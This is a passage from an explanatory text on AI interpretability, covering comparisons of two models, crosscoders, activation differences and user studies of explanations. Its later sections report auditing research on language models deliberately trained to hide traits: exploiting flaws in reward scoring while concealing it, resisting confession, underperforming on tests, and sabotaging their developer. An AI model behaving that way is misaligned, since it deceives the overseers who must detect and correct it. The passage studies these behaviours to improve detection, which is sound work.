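Stronger evidence comes from editing the descriptions. For the verse about the carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed the other words to match, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The change worked about half of the time, and when it did, the model usually ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

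This might only show that adding the word "mouse" to an activation makes the model more likely to write it. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, odd answers became more common than after a random change to the activation, although the edit didn't mention any particular number.

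An NLA also led to a finding its developers could confirm in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

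The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

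These error rates cover only statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. No such check exists for a description that attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model. The description may also include information that is in the activation but does not affect the answer. The researchers therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them, as they did with the attribution graph for the rigged tool. For a claim about one component, patching is the most direct of these tests, and in the loan network it takes a single extra run.

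## Explaining how two models differ

The bank's auditor wants to know what changed when the bank replaced its model in January. Suppose the old model was the usual f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 and the new one is

g = 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3

with the same cut-off of 3 for approval. The obvious way to compare them is to explain each model separately and put the explanations side by side. The first four rows give values for job, credit history and savings, in that order.

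| | Old model f | New model g |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-dependence slopes | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Average absolute Shapley values | 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Applicant A's Shapley values from zero | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Permutation importance for the score | 2, 2.25, 2.25 | 2, 1.125, 1.125 |
| Kinds of applicant approved | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Model g gives 3.5 to applicants with a job and exactly one of the other two facts, while f gives them 2. Two of the eight kinds of applicant fit this description, including B's. An auditor who relied on the first three rows would conclude that nothing had changed, because those rows are the same for both models. The drop in permutation importance shows that the models differ, but not which applicants are affected.

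Some other explanations would have exposed the change. A steady job makes no difference to the approval rate under f, but raises it by 50 percentage points under g. B's Shapley values, computed with a baseline of zero, are (2, 0, 0) under f and (2, 1.5, 0) under g. But the auditor would already need to suspect that the change affected decisions to choose the first comparison, or that it affected people like B to choose the second.

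Explanations can also differ when the models' predictions are nearly the same. For almost everyone, the three formulas in the third section produced the same score, but their partial-dependence slopes for credit history were very different.

### Explaining the disagreement itself

A safer method is to run both models on the same inputs and explain where their outputs differ. For the loan scores, g − f is 1.5 for applicants with exactly one of credit history and savings, and 0 for everyone else. A linear surrogate fitted to this difference would return 0.75 for everyone and have an R² of 0, because the models differ only in how they combine the two facts. Rules can describe this difference because a single rule can include conditions on both facts.

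*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeltaXplainer, a method that generates rules describing where two models disagree. It works on any two models that make yes-or-no predictions from numerical data, and it needs only their outputs. It pools the training data of both models and labels each row 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. It then fits a decision tree to these labels and turns every path that ends in "disagree" into a rule. The analyst sets the minimum share of rows that each leaf of the tree must hold, and a higher minimum produces fewer, broader rules.

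The ideal output for the loan decisions is two rules, "job and credit history but no savings" and "job and savings but no credit history". Each covers one applicant in eight, so a minimum coverage of 25% would exclude both. A tree that only makes splits with an immediate benefit could miss them too. It would split first on having a job, since the decision changes only for people who have one. Among those people, the decision changes for anyone with either savings or credit history but not both, the kind of pattern that the trees in ProxySPEX also miss. The tree would stop at the rule "has a job", which is wrong for half of the people it covers.

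To test the method, Rida and colleagues took 10,000 records in time order, split them at a random point and altered the second part. They trained one random forest on the first part and another on both parts. The alteration was either random noise, a shuffling of feature values, or an abrupt shift that added a fixed amount to several features. The table gives averages over 10 runs on electricity-price data. Recall is the share of real disagreements that the rules cover, and precision is the share of covered cases that are real disagreements.

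| Change to the data | Minimum per leaf | Recall | Precision | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | One record | 0.39 | 0.39 | 61.5 |
| Noise | 1% | 0.25 | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled values | One record | 0.51 | 0.55 | 549.6 |
| Shuffled values | 1% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 30.3 |
| Abrupt shift | One record | 0.84 | 0.86 | 45.0 |
| Abrupt shift | 1% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 7.5 |

After the abrupt shift, DeltaXplainer caught most of the disagreements between the two forests with only seven or eight rules. After the noise, it missed most of them. Its accuracy was still 0.95 with the 1% minimum, but only because the forests agreed on most records. After the shuffling, it produced about 550 rules that each covered 0.08% of the records, or roughly 44% in total. The forests therefore seem to have disagreed often, but in too many scattered places for a short list of rules to cover.

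Results on artificial loan applications were more extreme. After the abrupt shift, a single rule with two conditions caught every disagreement in one version of the data. After the noise, recall was never above 0.12, and a 1% minimum left no rules, so an empty list of rules is not evidence that two models agree. The analyst should count the disagreements first, which takes one run of each model per input.

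In an example from another version of the loan data, four rules covered 640 of the 10,000 applicants, all with salaries above about 170,825. Some of the rules mention ages over 109, because the simulated shift had produced such applicants. In real data, such a rule would suggest errors in the records. The rules don't show which model approves the people they cover. A bank should probably label "newly approved" and "newly denied" applicants separately, since they call for different responses. Rida and colleagues measured how short the rules were but did not test whether people understood them.

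### When many models are equally accurate

The bank could have ended up with f or g by chance. Training on one dataset can produce many models that predict about equally well but use different patterns. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance in 2019 to show how much a feature's importance varies among such models. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear formulas, and a tolerance ε for extra error. Every model M in the class whose error is within ε of a reference model's counts as a good one. The result for feature j is a range instead of a single number:

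from the minimum to the maximum of importance of j in M, over all M with error(M) ≤ error(reference) + ε

For example, the three formulas from the third section agree on at least 98% of applicants, so they would predict repayments almost equally well. The permutation importances of credit history and savings each range from 0 to 4.5 among the formulas, while that of the job is always 2. An explanation of one formula would correctly describe how much that formula relies on credit history, but it couldn't support the claim that good lending requires credit history. An importance that stays well above 0 in every formula, like the job's, is much better evidence that good predictions need the feature.

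The range depends on the chosen class and tolerance, and finding its ends is much harder for neural networks than for linear formulas. As with low conditional importance, two ranges that start at 0 don't mean that the bank can drop both features.

The bank used one particular model to refuse B, so B still needs an explanation of that model. But if an equally accurate model would have approved B, the bank chose between them for some reason other than accuracy, and it should be able to defend that choice. Rida and colleagues point out that existing measures of such disagreement don't identify the groups it affects. Rules fitted to the disagreement could identify those groups.

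### Comparing language models by what they write

An analyst comparing two chatbots needs descriptions of systematic differences, such as "the new model uses more tables", and a way to test them. Labelling every difference as a disagreement would be pointless, because two chatbots almost never give word-for-word identical answers. *VibeCheck* (2024), an early method for this, looks for descriptions of systematic differences and scores them partly by how well they identify which model wrote an answer.

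*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding descriptions of how two models differ. Both start by giving the two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the simpler method, another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences. A language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis that one model does something more than the other. The second method feeds both sets of answers to a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), picks the latents that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and turns these into descriptions.

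The researchers test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A language model judges whether the behaviour is stronger in one answer than the other, and if so, in which. This gives two numbers:

frequency = pairs that differ in the behaviour / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the named model shows more of it / pairs that differ in the behaviour

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Accuracy and frequency need to be reported separately because a rare difference can be perfectly reliable. For example, the researchers examined a Qwen model whose fine-tuning (further training) on risky financial advice had made it give harmful advice more generally. The hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%.

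Overall, the methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency. The simpler method gave broader descriptions and was the only one to detect that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported an increase in tables, while the SAE method reported an increase in the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. Counting confirmed that the share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented.

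Both methods failed on a Gemma model whose fine-tuning had led it to assume that its user is a woman. They correctly found that its answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive, but this was only a side effect of the training. The model never stated its assumption in the collected answers, and few of the prompts gave it a reason to. Comparing outputs can reveal only the differences that appear in them, so the findings depend largely on the choice of prompts. Prompts about clothes or health might have worked better.

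Testing on new prompts is important because a long list of answers will always contain some accidental patterns. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically forms each hypothesis from 20 pairs of answers, then tests it statistically on different prompts. All answers to one prompt stay on the same side of the split, so recognising a prompt isn't enough to pass the test.

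An analyst who can see the scores each model gives to possible next tokens may find changes that the generated text doesn't show. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose scores differ between the models, and argues that these differences can reveal a new behaviour even on text unrelated to it. Kempf and colleagues also tried a token-level comparison and found mainly differences in formatting. The two attempts used different models and measures, so the results don't settle whether the idea works, but they suggest that someone still has to turn the tokens into a description of behaviour.

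### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the activations of two models. It resembles an SAE but learns one set of latents for both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to study how two versions of Gemma 2 2B differ, one trained only to continue text and the other trained to chat.

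The analyst runs the same text through both models and records their activations at one layer. The crosscoder combines the two activations into a single list of latents z, most of them 0, and then rebuilds each model's activation from that list:

â_old = Σⱼ zⱼ · dⱼ,old + b_old

â_new = Σⱼ zⱼ · dⱼ,new + b_new

A latent has the same value zⱼ for both models but adds a different vector, dⱼ, to each model's activation. Training in the original version minimises

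|a_old − â_old|² + |a_new − â_new|² + λ · Σⱼ zⱼ · (|dⱼ,old| + |dⱼ,new|)

where the last term favours few active latents and short vectors.

The lengths of a latent's two vectors then show which model uses it. One common measure is

relative lengthⱼ = ½ · (1 + (|dⱼ,new| − |dⱼ,old|) / the longer of the two)

A latent's relative decoder norm is 0 if the latent helps reconstruct only the old model's activations, 1 if it helps reconstruct only the new model's, and 0.5 if its vectors for the two models have equal length. Minder and colleagues count latents with values below 0.1 as old-only, above 0.9 as new-only, and between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. The analyst reads the texts that most strongly activate the new-only latents, describes each latent, and tests the description by steering the model with the latent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that finding a latent for confessing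 past faults only in the fine-tuned model doesn't show that this model uses it.

### Shared latents that look specific

Minder and colleagues found that many new-only latents in the original crosscoder are artefacts of its penalty. One cause is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose both models store whether someone has savings as one number. For people with savings, the number is 1 in the new model and 0.5 in the old one. For everyone else, it is 0 in both. With λ = 1 and a latent that is 1 for people with savings, the best vector has length 0.5 for the new model and 0 for the old one. A nonzero vector would help rebuild the old model's activation, but the penalty outweighs that gain. The relative length is therefore 1, which wrongly suggests that only the new model stores whether someone has savings.

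Latent decoupling can also make a shared concept look like two model-specific ones. Suppose both models store savings equally strongly. The crosscoder could use one shared latent with two vectors of length 1, or a separate latent for each model, each with one vector of length 1. The penalty is 2λ per person with savings in either case, so nothing in the training discourages the second solution.

To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling, which finds the multiple of the latent's new-model vector that best fits each model's activations. In the shrinkage example, this multiple is 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one. Their ratio, 0.5, correctly shows that the old model stores savings half as strongly. A latent that is really specific to the new model has a ratio near 0. Repeating the calculation separately for what the crosscoder rebuilt and what it missed shows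 which of the two errors occurred.

They also changed the training by using a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents across a batch of texts and drops the penalty on vector length. Without the penalty, there is no incentive to shrink the old model's vector to 0. The limit on latents also favors one shared latent over two separate ones, since two would use up more of the limit.

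Most of the 3,176 latents that the original crosscoder classified as specific to the chat model failed the scaling test, while most of those from the BatchTopK version passed. To test whether the latents matter for behaviour, the researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the old model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to the chat model's own.

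Near the start of the answers, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative lengths closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the half with the highest relative lengths closed no more of the gap than the other half. However, latent scaling identified the original crosscoder's useful latents almost as well as the BatchTopK version did, so an analyst with an existing crosscoder may not need to retrain it.

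Many of the specific latents were easy to interpret. One responded to questions about the model's own feelings, another to false statements by the user, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were mainly active on the markers between the user's messages and the model's. But the crosscoder left out a lot. Over complete answers, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

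A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now stores in a different direction or uses on different occasions. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this by measuring the angle between a shared latent's two vectors, which separates latents that training preserved, strengthened or weakened from latents it redirected. A latent that appears specific to one model has no second vector to compare, so the analyst should treat its specificity as a hypothesis.

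### Narrow fine-tuning and a simpler method

A company may fine-tune a model for a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about one product. Researchers imitate this with test models that have a known peculiarity, so they can check whether a method finds it. Crosscoders do badly on these test models. The new behaviour is rare and adds little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active latents for what the models have in common.

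It may be enough to subtract one model's activations from the other's, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It runs both models on 10,000 random web texts and computes, at each of the first five tokens,

δ = average of (a_new − a_old)

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning. The researchers identify the tokens δ most resembles and also add δ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and when asked for a joke, the model wrote something like a baking manual.

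To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 test models had been trained to do. With δ, the agent identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the models when it could ask them five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. Without δ, it identified the topic for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

These results depend on the fine-tuning being narrow. A model can reduce its error on 40,000 documents about one subject by favouring that subject everywhere, even at the start of unrelated texts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer identified the topic reliably. Mixing also made some models less likely to learn the false facts. A developer who wanted to hide a fine-tune could do the same, so an auditor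 shouldn't take an uninformative δ as a sign that nothing changed.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, instead modify the crosscoder. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and add a term to the training loss:

|(a_new − a_old) − Σⱼ zⱼ · (dⱼ,new − dⱼ,old)|²

The sum includes only the other 80% of the latents, so those latents have to account for the difference between the models. The training texts include answers written by each model, which concentrates the data on cases where the models behave differently.

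They tested the method on ten models: six trained on harmful advice, two on false facts, one to hide a secret word, and one that developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, they steered with the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned version. At least one of the three had the expected effect in every model. An earlier design with reserved shared latents succeeded on six models, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts for one of them).

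Steering with a latent from one of the baking models made even the original model endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. In the models trained on harmful advice, one latent controlled the harmful advice and another controlled refusals.

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this is really a miss rate, the share of test models on which a method finds no working latent. Often only the first of the three chosen latents had any effect, so some chosen latents are false alarms. A check on two identical copies of a Llama model is more reassuring, because the method found no false difference between them. The latents' relative lengths all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means shared.

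Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as ADL. The two got similar grades on harmful advice and false facts, and both got full marks on the secret word. ADL did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used ADL's best published scores and a different grading model. ADL's agent could also question the models, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only a fixed set of examples.

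Kassem and colleagues argue that Delta-Crosscoder takes less analysis because it needs no agent. But it trains on about 200 million tokens, including 200,000 answers that the two models must first generate. ADL uses the start of 10,000 texts, and it identified most topics without anyone questioning the models. ADL therefore seems the better first step for a narrow fine-tune. Delta-Crosscoder is worthwhile when the analyst needs to separate several effects or suppress one of them, because ADL gives a single average direction at each token position. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an option in between, an SAE trained directly on the activation differences.

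### Models with different architectures

Subtracting activations makes no sense for two separately trained models, because the hundredth number in one model's activation doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other's. The models may also split text into tokens differently. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns separate vectors for each model.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. The method matches stretches of text that the two models tokenise differently, and divides the latents in advance into one group for each model and a shared group. A latent in Llama's group can't help rebuild Qwen's activations, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one.

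On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model, but it usually also produced more false alarms. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

To check a latent on real models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with the latent and the second with the mapped latent, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. If the effects differ, the latent is probably specific to the first model, although a poor map could also cause the difference.

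In Qwen, the researchers found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Raising it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, where the model would normally refuse to answer, and lowering it produced a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a latent for American exceptionalism. Changing either latent had almost no effect on the other model. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they were surprised to find a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Raising it made the model refuse to give the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Lowering it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made up the copyrighted text instead of reproducing it.

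Most of the latents in the model-specific groups did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in every run, but the paper gives two counts for the American exceptionalism latent, two of three runs in one place and four of five in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find possible differences, then verifying each one by steering and by separate tests of behaviour. Even a verified latent doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept, because Llama can contain information about the Party's positions without storing it in a comparable direction.

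The method may also need changes for models that differ more in structure. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but the paper leaves open whether its latents are meaningful.

### Choosing a comparison

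| Pair of models | Start with | Continue with |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a model for tables | A count of changed outputs on current inputs | Rules fitted to the disagreements |
| New version of a chatbot, outputs only | Hypotheses from paired answers, tested on new prompts | Prompts aimed at the behaviours that matter most |
| Narrow fine-tune, with access to activations | Average activation differences | Delta-Crosscoder, if the effects need separating |
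| Broad fine-tune, with access to activations | Paired answers | A BatchTopK crosscoder, with latent scaling and causal tests |
| Two unrelated language models | Paired answers | A crosscoder with separate groups of latents, if both models' activations are available |

For most language models, comparing their answers to the same prompts is a sensible first step because it requires no access to the internals and finds differences that users will notice. An auditor who has both models' activations and suspects a hidden change should compare those too, since the answers of the Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman showed no sign of that assumption.

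A crosscoder with separate groups is a poor choice for comparing a model with its fine-tune. In early experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", a known problem that makes it hard to isolate what is specific to one model. They leave investigating the cause to future work.

For the bank, the count and the rules are enough. Two of the eight kinds of applicant get a different decision, and both have a job and either a credit history or savings, but not both. The auditor can check this with 16 model runs and then ask whether the bank meant to start lending to these applicants.

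## Whether explanations help people do their task

The financial adviser has to tell clients who have no savings whether saving would get them the loan. Saving would work only for those with a long credit history, so an adviser who tells everyone to save is right for two of the four kinds of client. A ranking that correctly lists savings among the most important features would probably make the adviser more confident in this advice without making it more accurate. An adviser given the equally correct rule that savings help only people with a long credit history would be right every time.

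### Measuring the benefit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure the benefit of an explanation by the decisions people make:

value of an explanation = average score with it − average score without it

The researcher first has to define the task by specifying which actions people can take, which fact determines the right one, and how many points each outcome earns. Everyone sees the input and the model's prediction, and a randomly chosen group also sees the explanation.

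Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation can't help someone who already makes perfect use of the input and the prediction. A program computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation adds no information about the right answer. Explanations can therefore only help people use information they would otherwise overlook. Before running a trial, it is worth checking how much anyone could gain and how well people do unaided. The adviser could gain at most 50 percentage points, or nothing if they had already noticed the pattern in past applications.

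A simple control can change how a result looks. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake.

| What people saw | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heat map over the words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heat map over random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlighting, shown in the last row, helped nearly as much as LIME, so most of LIME's gain may have had nothing to do with which words it picked. In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points. The reanalysis suggests that this was predictable, because the explanations offered little that people had not already used in their judgements.

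### Satisfaction and usefulness

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them do their task. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a scheme that separates the quality of the explanation, the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, and performance. Performance includes relying on a model appropriately and finding its faults.

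In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared how satisfying explanations were with how useful they were. They recruited 42 people online to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with and without explanations of a classifier. They counted an explanation as useful if people answered faster with it.

| Explanation | Scope | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Chosen as most trustworthy | Response times |
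|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, shown as words | Global | 3.04 | 27 of 39 | Generally longer |
| Decision tree, shown as rules | Global | 2.96 | 9 of 39 | Shorter |
| Anchors, a rule for similar reviews | Between the two | 2.62 | 1 of 39 | Shorter, and the most useful overall |
| LIME, shown as words | Per-input | 2.55 | 2 of 39 | Mixed |

Participants liked and trusted the global explanations more, but Cesarini and colleagues concluded that rules and more local explanations were more useful. The participants' comments suggest that they trusted explanations whose words sounded right for a film review. The logistic regression matched the classifier on about 99% of reviews, but participants had no way of knowing this and would probably have trusted an inaccurate surrogate with equally sensible words.

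Speed is a weak measure of usefulness, since people can answer faster because they have stopped thinking. The task also suits per-input explanations, because it concerns one review at a time. These results don't show that LIME would help more than a global surrogate for a risk manager who wants to know how a model treats all applicants.

### Predicting the model's output

Asking people to predict what a model will do tests more directly whether they understand it. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an influential test like this on text and tabular data in 2020. In one version, people studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's outputs on new inputs without explanations. In the other, they saw an input and its output, then predicted what the model would do after a change to the input. Comparing people's predictions before and after they saw explanations isolated the explanations'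 effect.

Few of the five methods tested clearly helped people predict a model's behavior. LIME helped them predict its outputs on tabular data, and a method based on prototypes (typical examples) helped them predict how changes to an input would affect the output. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped them.

Researchers now also run such tests with language models in place of people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores an interpretability tool by how much better an AI predictor does with it than without it. This makes it easy to compare many tools, but a tool that helps an AI predictor may still be unreadable to a loan officer.

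### Relying on the model when it is right

A doctor or loan officer who uses a model's predictions needs to follow the correct ones and reject the others. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an explanation helps with this. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70% | 40% | 68 |
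| Prediction and explanation | 80% | 50% | 74 |
| Following every prediction | 100% | 100% | 80 |

The explanation improves people's accuracy by 6 points, but only because they follow the model more often. They are no better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones, and they would be even more accurate if they always followed it. If the model later became less accurate, following it more often would hurt them. A trial should therefore report separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

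*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people follow its predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. Average accuracy and the match between people's confidence and their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, which matters in an emergency department even if accuracy stays the same.

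Earlier meta-analyses found similar results. The paper cites one in which explanations based on features or rules often brought no improvement over predictions alone, and Guo and colleagues cite another that found no significant improvement in decisions. These are averages over very different tasks, so explanations could still help in a particular hospital or bank, but a team shouldn't assume that they will.

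*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In one experiment, on architectural styles, people also did worse when they later worked without the AI. According to the review, these experiments measured how well people and the AI did together, so the harm could come from changes in trust rather than from misunderstanding the model.

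### Finding faults

Engineers often want explanations to reveal faults that ordinary testing missed. For example, a network may learn to recognise a disease from a mark that one hospital puts on its scans. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same accidental pattern as the training data, so accuracy stays high. It also reports that audits using explanations have repeatedly exposed such faults in accurate models.

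Investigators succeed much more easily when they know what to look for. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added coughs to the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. But in the recording shown, the explanation of a model trained on the original data also gave the cough some importance. The researchers could tell the two cases apart because they had added the cough themselves.

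In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and three colleagues trained image models to rely on planted signals, then tested whether attributions, concept activation vectors and rankings of influential training examples could reveal those signals. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a spurious signal that the model did not use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

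Readers may not use the evidence an explanation contains. Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human auditor and judged whether a model had been trained on the toxic comments. The three most important latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contained nearly all the information needed for the best possible judgement. Showing the auditor these three latents improved its accuracy by only 2 points, and showing it five improved its accuracy by 4.

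### Looking for hidden traits in language models

An auditing game tests fault-finding on a larger scale. One group trains a model to have a hidden trait, and another group tries to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four human teams, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers and to conceal this goal. Three teams discovered the goal. They could question the model and examine its weights and training data, while the fourth team could only question it, so the game doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference.

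People can play the game only once before they know the answer, so Anthropic later built an AI auditor to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the auditor succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When another agent pooled the findings of many auditors, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to these successes. But Anthropic had also developed the auditor on this game, so the results may be better than they would be elsewhere.

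Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each version learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received weaker or stronger training not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

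| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

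Questioning these models worked better than using tools that access their internals. Those tools did raise the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. The models in that group had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

Results for individual behaviours varied more than the averages. With a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, and in 8 with an SAE, whose latents indicated regulation as a topic. With two of the questioning tools, it succeeded in 15. No tool that used internals helped to find another behaviour, which was to praise the work of Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented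 users from Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

The results are mixed partly because some models reveal their traits when questioned, which leaves little for other tools to add. *Pando* (2026) tested this with models that followed a planted rule and explained themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning did at least as well as every method that used internals. Those methods helped only if they isolated the information behind the decision. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the result also depends on the trait. All three internal tools helped the auditor with models that had a planted racial bias in clinical questions, but steering made the auditor less successful with models that had an age bias. Auditors with chat alone did better on models that mentioned their bias more often.

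An auditor with limited time should therefore start by asking the model many varied questions, and add tools that examine its internals if it seems to be hiding something or the auditor learns nothing from its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one game in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

These games measure detection better than false alarms. AuditBench lets an auditor make nine wrong guesses alongside a right one without penalty, and every one of its 56 models has a hidden behaviour to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but the study had only five models, and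 the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their sabotage.

### Why faithful explanations fail their readers

AuditBench shows several ways an agent can fail to use its tools well. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could have the model continue raw text, the agent never did. Steering models towards honesty produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then pursued. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE's latents pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

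People can similarly misread an explanation by using it to answer a question it doesn't address. For example, a loan officer might take B's zero attribution for savings to mean that savings wouldn't help B. The attribution is correct for its baseline, so improving its fidelity wouldn't prevent this mistake.

An explanation can also overload its reader, as the long surrogates in the stroke audits probably would, but shortening it may make it less faithful to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their SAE several times before the agent could use it. A team can find out how much detail its readers can handle by testing a short and a long version of the same explanation.

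People can also misplace their trust when an explanation is sound. A doctor may take a heat map centred on a tumour as evidence that the model's diagnosis is right, although the map shows only which pixels influenced the diagnosis.

### Do laboratory tasks understate the benefits?

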